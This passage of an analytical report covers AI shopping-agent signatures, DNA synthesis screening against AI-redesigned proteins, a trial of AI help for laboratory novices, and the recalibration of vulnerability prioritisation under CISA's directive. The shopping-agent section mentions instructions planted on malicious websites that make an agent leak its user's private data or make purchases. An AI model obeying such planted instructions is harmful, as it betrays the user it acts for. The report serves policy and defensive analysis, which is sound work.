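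ChatGPT Agent, the one agent that identified itself with a signature in the Inria test, similarly got stuck at Turnstile, while OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome got through. Fayolle and colleagues suspect something in its request headers but don't specifically blame the signature.

If merchants start to welcome AI agents, criminals will have a reason to imitate those agents. *Proof-of-Agentness* points out that ordinary scripts can pass as AI agents by using the same interfaces. Signatures prevent this only if merchants treat unsigned agents differently, but a merchant that rejects all unsigned agents will lose customers whose agents haven't joined a signing scheme. *Spreedly adds Riskified fraud checks for AI agent orders* (Pincovski, 2026) reports that since November 2026, merchants that use the payment platform Spreedly have been able to set their own rules for agents' orders through the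 fraud company Riskified.

A valid signature also doesn't prove that the customer wanted the purchase. In PYMNTS's *Agentic Payments Are About to Break the Meaning of an Authorized Transaction* (2026), Troy Mann of the financial technology company FIS asks who gave the machine permission to spend, and whether the bank can prove it. The answers could determine who pays when something goes wrong. In a Spreedly survey of 2,000 US adults, 31% didn't know who is responsible for a faulty AI purchase, though Spreedly has a commercial interest in that worry. An approved agent can also be deceived. Wang and colleagues warn that instructions planted on malicious websites can make an agent reveal its user's private information. If such instructions made an agent buy something, the purchase would still have a valid signature.

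## Biosecurity screening lists and AI-designed proteins

Companies that make synthetic DNA get almost no feedback from real attacks, whereas payment companies learn from disputed charges. James Diggans, vice president of policy and biosecurity at the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, says in Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* that "close to zero" people have tried to make malicious proteins. He can count only the attempts that someone noticed, because a dangerous order that passes screening looks like any other sale. The evidence on how well screening works against AI therefore comes from deliberate tests.

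A researcher can order a gene by sending its sequence to a manufacturer, which assembles the DNA and ships it. Cells can then use the gene to make a protein. AI models can design proteins only on a computer, so anyone who wants to use a design first needs DNA for it. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) calls DNA synthesis a "choke point" for this reason.

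### How suppliers check an order

Screening began as a voluntary practice. In 2002, scientists chemically synthesised poliovirus, showing that the technology could be misused. Private organisations had developed screening software by the mid-2000s, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, introduced common standards in 2009 and has since updated them twice, partly in response to AI, according to *ADAPT*, a 2026 proposal for a programme to detect biological threats created with AI.

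The US health department followed in 2010 with guidance that recommended three checks: customer screening, sequence screening and follow-up screening. According to *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, a report from the think tank Institute for Progress, sequence screening software looks for the closest match to the order in a public database of known sequences. If that match comes from a harmful pathogen, the software flags the order and the company's experts review it.

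Like Microsoft's ratings, the result is a label, not a probability. Screening can fail by passing a dangerous order or by flagging a harmless one. False alarms take up reviewers' time and delay honest researchers, who make up nearly all customers. If a supplier handled a million orders a year and a stricter setting flagged an extra 0.1% of them, its experts would have 1,000 more orders to review, probably without finding an attacker.

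Screening also depends on which sequences count as dangerous. The US health department (HHS, 2023) advises suppliers to start with sequences from regulated organisms and toxins, and to expand screening to all sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity as knowledge and methods improve. HHS also asked for ways to identify sequences designed to evade the lists, so officials had anticipated the problem before anyone published a large test of it.

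### Assumptions about the buyer

A list of dangerous sequences contains no estimate of an attacker's skill, but how much protection it gives still depends on what a buyer can do.

Sequence comparison works only if a dangerous order resembles something already known. This was a fairly safe assumption while few people could design a very different protein with the same effect, so most copied or slightly altered natural ones. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an opinion article in The Scientist, argues that the method becomes less reliable once AI can redesign a sequence while preserving its dangerous function. AI then does the skilled design work, although a person may still place the order and do everything that follows.

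The other assumption is that few people have the laboratory skill to turn a tube of DNA into something harmful. A screening system that occasionally misses a dangerous order may be good enough if very few buyers could use the DNA to cause harm. If AI gave many more people that skill, each missed order would be more likely to lead to harm, even though the screening software was no worse.

A novice would need AI both to design a protein that passes screening and still works, and to replace years of laboratory training. A trained biologist may need help only with the design. Researchers have tested these two obstacles separately.

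### Screening software against redesigned proteins

Wittmann and colleagues used open-source AI design software to produce about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, then tested whether the screening tools used by DNA suppliers would flag them. They did all the work on computers and made none of the proteins.

The tools flagged nearly all the proteins in their original form but missed many of the variants. One tool missed more than 75% of the potential toxins, according to Science magazine's news story *Made-to-order bioweapons?*. An earlier version of the paper, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, reports that "not all" the tools could reliably detect redesigned sequences, which implies that some already could.

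After developers updated the software during the project, the tools detected on average 97% of the variants that computer scores had marked as more likely to work like the original protein.

The 97% average applies only to the variants judged more likely to work, so the number missed can't be calculated from the total of 76,000 variants. Science News reports that the updated tools missed about 3% of variants, which a reader could take to mean 3% of the total, or about 2,300. Because the 3% is an average across all the tools, it also isn't directly comparable with the 75% miss rate before the update, which came from the worst tool.

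An average can also hide differences between tools. Four tools would average 97% if each caught 97% of the variants, or if three caught all of them and the fourth caught 88%. Suppliers normally screen orders only with the software they have chosen, so a regulator would want to know the lowest rate as well as the average.

The developers also updated the tools in response to the kind of redesign the team was studying. The 97% is therefore good evidence that they fixed the weakness the team found, but weaker evidence that the tools would catch variants from later or different design models. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports a harder follow-up test of four updated tools. The test confirmed that the tools were effective, but Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, still considers it urgent to develop other ways of screening.

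Some of the team had a stake in the result. Co-author Diggans, for example, was an executive at a company that sells DNA, and DNA suppliers benefit if the public trusts their screening. But the problem would have been hard to find and fix without the suppliers.

The team treated the weakness like a software zero-day. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a project that began in late 2023 and included ten months of confidential work with outside partners to develop the tests and updates. The team published only in October 2025, after suppliers had widely adopted the updates. Because the team waited, the DNA companies avoided much of the gap between disclosure and repair that makes N-days dangerous. This worked because there are few screening tools, and it would be hard to repeat for software that runs on a billion machines.

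Wittmann and colleagues also had to decide how much to publish. Some experts they consulted wanted full openness so that other researchers could repeat the work, while some wanted to limit what an attacker could learn. The team gave its sensitive data and code to IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit that checks applicants' identities and intended uses before granting access. Legitimate researchers can still reproduce the study, which they can't do with Anthropic's Windows test because outsiders don't know which flaws the company used.

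### Whether the redesigned proteins work

A protein that passes screening is a threat only if it still has its harmful effect. The original test used computer scores to predict whether the proteins kept that effect, but such scores can't establish that a protein works.

In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign harmless proteins as stand-ins for dangerous ones, then tested in the laboratory whether the new versions still worked. AI could produce variants whose predicted structures were similar to the original, but a similar predicted structure did not guarantee activity. They concluded that the design systems were not powerful enough to reliably rewrite a protein so that it stayed active and avoided detection.

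This makes the original result less alarming. Many of the variants that the tools missed may have been useless, so the share missed overstated the share of attacks that would have succeeded. The laboratory study also found that checking the designs took considerable time, technical skill and money. AI can generate thousands of designs cheaply, but someone still has to test which ones work. A person without laboratory skill would have trouble telling a working design from a failed one.

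However, the word "reliably" limits the conclusion. Attackers don't need a method that works every time, so how much protection the low success rate gives depends on how many designs they can test. The stand-ins also may not behave like the dangerous proteins they represent, though testing those proteins would create the risk that the study was meant to assess.

The models are also old. The revised version of *Experimental evaluation of AI-driven protein design risks using safe biological proxies* limits its conclusion to models in common use in early 2024, when the work began. A finding that a system isn't "yet powerful enough" needs to be retested regularly, and this one is based on design tools from almost three years ago.

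Expert judgments about AI in biology have already gone out of date within months. In April 2025, the US National Academies of Sciences wrote that existing AI tools could not design a self-replicating organism such as a virus from scratch. That September, researchers published the first working genomes generated entirely by AI. They based the genomes on a virus that infects bacteria, and *ADAPT* notes that the results remained very similar to the natural virus, so existing screening could still detect them. The genomes were therefore consistent with the assumption that threats resemble something known, but they showed how quickly the design tools were improving.

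### Novices in the laboratory

Researchers have also directly tested the assumption that laboratory skill is scarce. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the largest public randomised trial of whether AI models help novices with this kind of laboratory work. Earlier laboratory studies had ten or fewer participants or covered only short tasks, and most other studies asked people to plan experiments on paper.

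The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, both groups worked on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and 39 four-hour sessions, but no instructions beyond the goal of each task and no human help apart from safety training. Assessors judged success without knowing each participant's group.

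The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers were switched off, so they can't explain the results. Participants also had four hours of training in using the models.

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only | Chance of a result at least this favourable to AI if it made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 76% |
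| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 6% |
| Same task, counting only people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 2.5% |

AI made no detectable difference to the main outcome, completion of the three core tasks. The cell culture result among regular attenders appears to favor AI, but it was one of several comparisons, so a result with a 2.5% probability is less surprising than it would be alone. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined data from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Values from 0.74 to 2.62 were plausible, so AI could have reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

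The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect on the core tasks. If AI doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and this one had fewer than 80 in each. The result is evidence against a dramatic effect from mid-2025 models, such as enabling most novices to complete the work, but not against a moderate one.

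AI did seem to help people get started and make partial progress. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate than the other group on 21 of them. The AI group also finished the cell culture task about six days sooner. With more time, some of that partial progress might have turned into success, though the trial can't show how much.

The models were least useful for analysing genetic sequences or choosing specific materials, because they often gave wrong answers. Participants also had trouble getting good answers from them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. By the end, participants with AI thought it less helpful than they had in week two, while those without it had become more convinced that it would have helped.

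Some of these obstacles, such as the wrong answers about sequences, could shrink as models improve. Others, such as learning to handle living cells without contaminating them, require practice that a better model can't do for the user. Hong and colleagues call for further laboratory trials as models improve, because benchmark scores had suggested a larger benefit than the participants got.

The low completion rates in both groups support the view that laboratory skill still matters. Only nine of the 153 novices completed the core tasks within eight weeks in a good laboratory. Those nine had no human teacher, and five of them had no AI either, so the need for skill did not stop every novice. The trial supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. It also did not test whether AI helps trained biologists, who could be more dangerous because they already have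 the practical ability.

The need for laboratory skill protects against novices better than sequence comparison protected against redesigned proteins before the updates. We can infer little from either result about the AI models of late 2026, because the design study used tools from early 2024 and the trial used models from mid-2025.

### Screening by function

Updating the existing software is the only recalibration with published results on a large scale. The updated software still compares orders with known sequences, so developers may have to update it again as design tools improve. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2026) predicts that screening will prevent widespread access to dangerous viruses for many years, but that advances in protein design will "gradually undermine its effectiveness".

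Some researchers want software to predict what a protein would do instead of checking what it resembles. *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) argues for this approach and says that a model can learn which proteins are dangerous despite the huge number of possible ones, because physics and chemistry allow only a small fraction to do anything useful, and those that work share constraints a model can learn. The paper proposes starting with toxins, which it describes as the easiest targets, and then moving on to the more complicated functions that make a pathogen dangerous.

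A function-based system would have to make the kind of prediction that failed in the laboratory study, where proteins with the right predicted structure often didn't work. That error is less serious in screening, where flagging an inactive protein creates a false alarm that takes a reviewer some time to check. False alarms become a problem if they are so common that reviewers stop taking them seriously, or if honest scientists, who increasingly use AI to design medicines, have to wait for approval of every new protein. It would be worse to predict that a working toxin is harmless, and the study's inactive proteins are little help in estimating how often that would happen.

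Developers of design tools can apply the same idea before anyone places an order. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats, describes software that screens requests to a protein-design tool by checking the structure and function of the protein that the user wants a new design to attach to. Checking this known target is easier than interpreting a protein nobody has seen before, but the check protects only the tools whose developers install it.

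According to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, Google DeepMind has built a proof of concept, SynthID Bio, that adds a hidden mark to AI-designed proteins without degrading their function. A supplier could use the mark to learn where a design came from. A missing mark, like a missing signature on a shopping agent's request, would prove little, because natural proteins and designs from other tools wouldn't have one either.

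### Shared tests and customer checks

Suppliers need shared tests to know whether any of these methods work. Software can look more reliable than it is when it is tested mostly on close relatives of the proteins it was trained on, so a good test needs unfamiliar examples. But a public collection of dangerous sequences that screening tools miss would help attackers. Ikonomova and colleagues offer their harmless proteins as a shared benchmark, which avoids this problem for tests of design tools. For screening tools, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is developing standards, databases and tests, as described in its *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* and in the new federal policy.

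The biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio has proposed that by 2030, more than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or DNA-making machines should screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If the 90% refers only to providers that screen, both targets could be met with about 72% of all companies identifying the sequences correctly. The targets are also percentages of companies rather than of orders, and one large manufacturer may sell more DNA than dozens of small ones.

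Monrad and colleagues also want legitimate customers to keep getting DNA cheaply and easily, which limits how far suppliers can tighten screening to compensate for AI. The automated screening system described above could help, because the software is free and keeps customers' orders confidential. Its developers hope this will make countries more willing to regulate companies that fear losing business to foreign competitors.

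Customer checks may be the most durable of these measures. Confirming who is buying a sequence, and why, gives some protection even if the sequence is AI-designed and resembles nothing on the list. The checks are less effective against someone with a legitimate job and harmful intentions. If suppliers keep records, they could recheck old orders with better software, and investigators could trace a sequence to its buyer. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers and scientists in an open letter asking for laws that require screening and recordkeeping. The Foundation for American Innovation co-organised the letter and announced it under the title *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

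### Rules in the US, the EU and the UK

The US has moved from voluntary guidance to conditions on research funding. In April 2024, the White House science office told recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed its framework (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). An executive order of May 2025 called for revising or replacing the framework. The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline (NTI, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*).

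| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers covered | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | Recipients and subrecipients of federal life sciences funding |
| How suppliers show that they comply | Mostly their own declarations | Certification, with screening tools that NIST has verified and tests by NIST |
| Machines that make DNA inside a laboratory | Rules on their sale | Machines must also refuse jobs that a verified screening tool hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions |
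| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Suppliers report unresolved concerns, and screening tools' operators report flagged orders directly to federal authorities |

Suppliers must also verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from federal funding for up to five years. The violation can also count against the researcher's whole institution. The policy takes effect in stages and applies in full from October 2027.

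The policy recalibrates screening most directly through NIST, which will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and the algorithm for identifying them, and will test screening tools and suppliers instead of relying on their own assurances. If NIST updates the tests as AI design improves, suppliers will learn about weaknesses before an attacker exploits them. But NIST's duties depend on available funding, and the policy requires a review only every four years, which is longer than the time since the Wittmann project began.

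The policy doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers that serve these customers as well as those the policy covers may screen everyone, but NTI points out that nothing requires them to. NTI wants Congress to combine two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that covers every supplier and authorises NIST to test tools against AI-designed sequences. The law would also have the Commerce Department review the rules every two years. NTI advocates stronger biosecurity rules, but the limited scope it criticises follows from the policy's reliance on research funding.

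The European Commission has included gene synthesis screening in a biotechnology measure, according to a January 2026 briefing from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). A Commission proposal becomes law only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments approve it. The UK government published guidance in October 2024 asking suppliers and their customers to follow screening standards voluntarily. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes efforts in the UK, the EU and New Zealand as "parallel initiatives" to those in the US.

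Hopkins, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, expects US rules to influence suppliers abroad even without an international agreement, because foreign companies would have to comply to sell to American customers. The November policy creates that incentive only for sales to federally funded researchers. A law covering the whole US market would extend it to every foreign supplier that sells there.

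## How vulnerability scores have been or could be recalibrated

On 10 June 2026, CISA ordered US civilian federal agencies to set patching deadlines by asking four questions about each vulnerability, none of which concerns its CVSS or EPSS score. Other approaches would keep the scores but change the evidence behind them, using newer attack records, tests in which AI models attempt exploits, or experts' estimates of how much AI helps attackers. Nobody appears to have shown that any of these changes ranks vulnerabilities better when the attacker is an AI.

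### Four questions instead of a score

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) gives attackers' use of AI as one reason for the change, because it may leave defenders less time between a patch and the first attack. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told reporters that defenders can't take weeks to patch systems that attackers can exploit autonomously, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*.

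An agency must determine whether the vulnerable machine is reachable from a public network, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog, whether an attacker can automate exploitation, and whether a successful attack gives partial or total control. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists the deadline for each of the 16 possible combinations of answers. The table below rearranges the combinations to show how an attacker's ability to automate exploitation affects the deadline.

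| In KEV catalog | Publicly exposed | Control gained | Deadline if attackers can't automate | Deadline if they can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next major upgrade | 60 days |
| No | No | Total | Next major upgrade | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days, with a forensic check |
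| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, with a forensic check | 3 days, with a forensic check |

Automation shortens the deadline in six of the eight rows. Agencies have three days to fix any vulnerability with at least three of the four risk factors. CISA found that only 1% of agencies' vulnerabilities would need fixing that quickly and that more than 60% could wait for the next system update.

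Carpenter (2026), in *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04*, considers the absence of CVSS the biggest change, because security teams usually start from the severity score. The answers to the directive's questions can also take precedence over Microsoft's ratings. For example, Microsoft rated exploitation "less likely" for the June 2026 Windows kernel flaw that the Zero Day Initiative's reviewer called wormable. If CISA's analysts agreed with the reviewer, an agency would have three days to fix the flaw on an exposed machine and 60 days on an internal one, even with no known attacks.

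The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It also objects that CISA's guidance doesn't cover flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them, or flaws that have no patch. The objection about missing patches is harder to answer, but the one about unlisted flaws is only partly right. An exposed, automatable flaw that gives total control has a three-day deadline whether or not CISA has listed it. If attackers can't automate exploitation of such a flaw, the deadline is 14 days, and it drops to three once CISA confirms an attack.

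Three days is still much longer than the hours Mythos Preview needed to write its Windows exploits. Butera said CISA had decided against a 24-hour deadline because it wanted one that agencies could meet. However, CISA's accompanying guidance recommends applying critical patches within 24 hours of a KEV listing, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. An agency can also change its deadline by taking a machine off the internet, which protects the machine from outsiders however skilled they are.

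The directive binds only civilian agencies, which must meet the deadlines from 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, is making its corresponding rules mandatory by the same date. CISA encourages everyone else to adopt the approach.

### Whether the automation answer assumes a human attacker

Exposure, KEV status and technical impact don't depend on the attacker's skill, but the answer to the automation question can. CISA took that question from Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a framework in which an organisation answers a few questions and looks up the result in a table. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of vulnerabilities, maintains the framework's documentation.

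CERT/CC's *Automatable (SSVC)* defines automation by the first four steps of an attack: finding targets, preparing the exploit, delivering it and making it work. If an attacker can't reliably automate every one of these steps, the vulnerability is rated "no". CERT/CC gives an example of an obstacle at each step. Attackers may be unable to search for the vulnerable component on a network, preparation may need "human direction for each target", common security settings may block delivery, or default defences such as randomised memory addresses may make the exploit unreliable.

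The second obstacle applies only if a person has to adapt the attack to each target. An AI agent might be able to do this instead, which would make the same flaw automatable. AI also weakens the last obstacle, since Mythos Preview has got past randomised memory addresses, but *ExploitGym* shows that such defences still stop many attempts. AI makes less difference to the other two, since a component that can't be reached from outside is closed to an AI as well.

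In its guide to SSVC, CISA (2022) ties the Automatable answer more closely to past attackers. The guide lists the code an attacker would have to write as one of the factors that affect automation. It doesn't allow "unknown" as an answer and tells analysts to choose the most reasonable assumption based on prior events, almost all of which in 2022 involved human attackers. CERT/CC's *Gathering Information about Automatable* is more cautious and treats yes as the safer assumption if nothing is known.

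However, neither definition requires a human attacker. Analysts answer yes if they can sketch a plausible way to automate all four steps, given what they know at the time. An analyst who knows what current models can do could answer yes for more flaws under the same wording. Butera's remark about autonomous exploitation suggests that CISA wants its analysts to think this way, but it isn't evidence that they do.

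The question about automation leaves out the price of an exploit, as the flaws in Anthropic's Windows test show. An attacker needs an ordinary account on the machine to use them, and according to CISA's guide, a login requirement usually prevents automation. Full control of the machine would count as total impact. Under the directive, an agency could therefore leave such a flaw on an internal machine until the next major upgrade, unless it was in the KEV catalog or a routine update fixed it sooner.

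That is defensible, because the obstacle is access, not skill. But under the guide, a login requirement no longer counts if another unpatched flaw easily gives a remote attacker an account. If AI makes such combinations easier to find, as Cloudflare's experience suggests, some "no" answers will be wrong for reasons an analyst looking at one flaw is unlikely to notice.

Garrity found in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that CISA had published SSVC answers for only 45.8% of CVEs. VulnCheck, where Garrity works, sells automatically generated answers that it says cover 90%. NIST promised to add SSVC data to its vulnerability database from 17 June 2026, according to Carpenter. However, Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) reports that submissions to the database rose 263% between 2020 and 2025,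 and that NIST now adds details such as severity scores only for the most critical flaws.

Answering SSVC questions automatically can reintroduce assumptions about human attackers. Securin's *SSVC just got teeth* says that suppliers can derive the automation and impact answers from a flaw's CVSS metrics. If an analyst rated attack complexity "high" because the exploit looked difficult to write, the derived answer on automation could be "no". Using a language model to answer the questions may cause the opposite error. Shaikh cites a study by Al Haddad and colleagues in which language models consistently overpredicted SSVC values and agreed poorly with expert labels.

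SSVC is at least easy to correct. In CERT/CC's *SSVC*, people design the table and remain responsible for it, while software can fill in the answers and start the patching. If an organisation regrets a decision, it can change the deadline in one row and see exactly which flaws the change affects. Nobody can do that with a model with more than a thousand inputs. Carpenter reports that CISA has committed to regularly reviewing the directive's results, so the agency may find out which rows need changing.

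### Retraining on newer attacks

The EPSS team has already recalibrated its score by retraining the model, most recently for version 5. Retraining doesn't require anyone to guess how AI attackers behave, because the model learns from what they did. But it can only learn from attacks that have already happened and that sensors detected.

The delay can be long even if the team retrains promptly. Suppose attackers start exploiting a group of low-scored flaws at a rate of 4% a month instead of 1%. Three months later, the team retrains a simple model that gives equal weight to each of the past 12 months. The average rate in its data is (9 × 1% + 3 × 4%) ÷ 12 = 1.75%, less than half the current rate. If the team retrained again after six months, the average would be 2.5%. It would reach 4% only after a year, provided attackers hadn't changed their habits again. A real model may adapt faster if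 its other inputs reflect the change. Using fewer months of data would also help, but the model would have fewer attacks to learn from, and attacks on any given flaw are rare.

Retraining a scoring model doesn't help with a flaw that attackers exploit before anyone publishes it, so faster repair is more useful for such flaws than better prediction. Czarniak (2026) writes in *Demystifying AI Exploits* that attacks that begin before a patch exists are why many security teams are considering AI agents that find and fix flaws themselves.

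Peter Mell of NIST and Jonathan Spring of CISA have proposed another way to use attack data, a metric called Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV) that estimates the probability that attackers have already exploited a flaw (SecurityWeek, *Vulnerability Exploitation Probability Metric Proposed by NIST, CISA Researchers*). They want defenders to use it alongside EPSS and the KEV catalog. LEV could help identify flaws missing from the catalog. Such omissions matter more under the new directive, because they can extend the deadline for fixing a flaw from three days to 14, or from 14 days to the next major upgrade. But like retraining, LEV covers attacks that have already happened.

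A simpler proposal is to combine existing scores. VentureBeat's *Claude Mythos exposed a hard truth* recommends checking the KEV catalog, EPSS and CVSS together, with a CVSS cutoff of 7.0. It reports that this covers 85.6% of exploited vulnerabilities and cuts urgent work by about 95%. But the coverage figure is based on known exploitation, so it doesn't measure how well the combination would work if AI attackers chose different flaws. All three sources would also tend to miss a new flaw with a modest severity score and a private exploit.

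### AI exploitation tests as an input

Testing a flaw could provide evidence before the first attack on it. Shaikh suggests running FORGE, the system that attacked flaws across the whole range of EPSS scores, on newly disclosed CVEs and using the results to help calibrate EPSS. Shaikh estimates that testing a year's 48,000 CVEs would cost about $72,000, at $1.50 per flaw. At the same price, testing the 100,222 CVEs that VulnCheck counted by mid-November 2026 would cost about $150,000, which is still small for a shared public resource.

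However, the results depend heavily on how the test works. Shaikh compared FORGE with CVE-GENIE, an earlier system that rebuilds the original software instead of writing a small test application around the vulnerable package, as FORGE does. Of the 603 flaws, FORGE alone succeeded on 182 and CVE-GENIE alone on 89, so their results differed for 45%. Some of this difference may come from how each system defines success, but many failures happened because a system couldn't build the software. An EPSS model that used either set of results would partly learn which programs are easy to install.

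Other published success rates vary even more. Shaikh cites one early test in which GPT-4 agents exploited 87% of 15 known flaws, and another in which the best system managed 13% of 40 critical flaws in web applications. Without a standard test, a change in the success rate could come from better models, different flaws or a better test environment.

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) raises a more basic objection, that capability tests cover only part of a risk assessment. The assessment also has to consider how often attackers would use the capability and how much harm they would do. Attackers are more likely to adopt AI if it lowers their costs, lets them attack more targets at once, needs little expertise or helps them avoid detection. A model can pass a test without offering any of these advantages over existing methods.

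Their main example is phishing. The FBI saw no notable increase in phishing reports in 2023, even though ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022 and language models write convincing emails cheaply. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit, recorded a sudden drop in attacks after March 2023, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away internet domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing emails was probably not what limited phishing, though they allow that attackers might have been slow to adopt the models.

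Slow adoption looks more plausible now than it did in early 2025, because reports of attacks in which AI acted at least partly on its own have since increased. The reports show that some attackers have adopted AI, but they don't show which AI-exploitable flaws those attackers will choose.

Retraining could partly overcome this objection. If the EPSS team added test results as an input, the model would weight them only as far as they had predicted real attacks. But the team would have to wait for enough attacks by AI to learn how well the results predict them, so the tests would lose some of their advantage in speed. And if a system succeeds on nearly every flaw it manages to set up, as FORGE did, its results would do little to distinguish the flaws attackers will exploit from the rest.

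Publishing the results would help attackers as well as defenders. Shaikh acknowledges that FORGE produces working exploits, although they target simplified applications and would need adapting for real ones. Shaikh has openly released the code and the result for each CVE.

### Expert estimates of how AI changes each step

Where there are no attack records, researchers can ask experts. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the expected harm from one type of attack into four factors:

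Expected annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack

The first step is to estimate each factor for attackers without useful AI. Experts then estimate how the factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. Finally, a computer draws many random values from the experts' ranges and combines them, which gives a distribution of possible damage instead of a single number.

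Small changes compound in such a model because it multiplies four factors. If AI raised each factor by 20%, expected damage would slightly more than double, because 1.2⁴ is about 2.07. If it raised each by 40%, damage would almost quadruple. Experts who differ modestly on every factor can therefore reach very different damage estimates.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to nine types of attack. In its models, the AI systems of 2025 raised the risk in seven of them. AI helped attackers on all four factors, and neither beginners nor advanced attackers consistently gained more. The researchers published their numbers so that others could see exactly where they disagree, but they advise against using them for decisions yet.

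A smaller study shows how wide the disagreement can be. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group attacking a large company was to succeed at one step, creating and deploying malware. Professional forecasters had put the chance of success without AI at 25%. The experts raised it to 30–35% for the models of early 2025, and to 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles.

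The individual answers are more informative than these ranges. One puzzle took the fastest human team about four hours. Five experts, in two separate groups, estimated the criminals' chance of success if they used a model that could solve it, then revised their estimates after a discussion.

| Expert | Group | First estimate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 55% | 60% |
| 3 | A | 40% | 55% |
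| 4 | A | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | B | 35% | 33% |
| 7 | B | 32% | 33% |

The final estimates imply that AI adds between 8 and 35 percentage points. Discussion made the experts within each group agree more but widened the gap between the groups' averages from about 18 points to 25. Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from a model that has it. Group B thought that few criminals know how to use a model well. It also thought that puzzles are isolated problems, whereas real malware development involves many connected ones.

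Five people are too few to show which view is more common among experts, let alone which is right. The virus trial with novices gives Group B some indirect support, since AI helped less in the laboratory than expected from benchmark scores, but writing malware requires no manual skill. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues conclude that more puzzles wouldn't settle the disagreement and recommend tests closer to real attacks, such as trials that compare people working with and without AI.

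Even precise estimates would not directly recalibrate EPSS or the Exploitability Index, because the estimates cover types of attack, such as ransomware against small companies, rather than individual flaws. A company could use them to set next year's security budget, but not to choose which of 1,000 patches to install first.

### When too many flaws become urgent

Xiao and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's ratings may need to change as capable models spread. Scores that are too low can be raised, but that doesn't increase the number of flaws a security team can fix. If Microsoft had rated every flaw from March 2026 "more likely", its customers would have had 83 priorities instead of six and would have needed another way to choose among them.

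The same could happen to the federal directive. A flaw can wait for the next major upgrade only if it isn't in the KEV catalog, the machine isn't exposed and attackers can't automate exploitation. If analysts decided that AI can automate every attack, no flaw could wait that long, and the more than 60% of vulnerabilities that CISA expected agencies to defer would have a 60-day deadline. More flaws would also move into the three-day group. Even without AI, CERT/CC's advice to assume exploitation can be automated when nothing is known could have part of this effect, because many CVEs have no official answer to that question.

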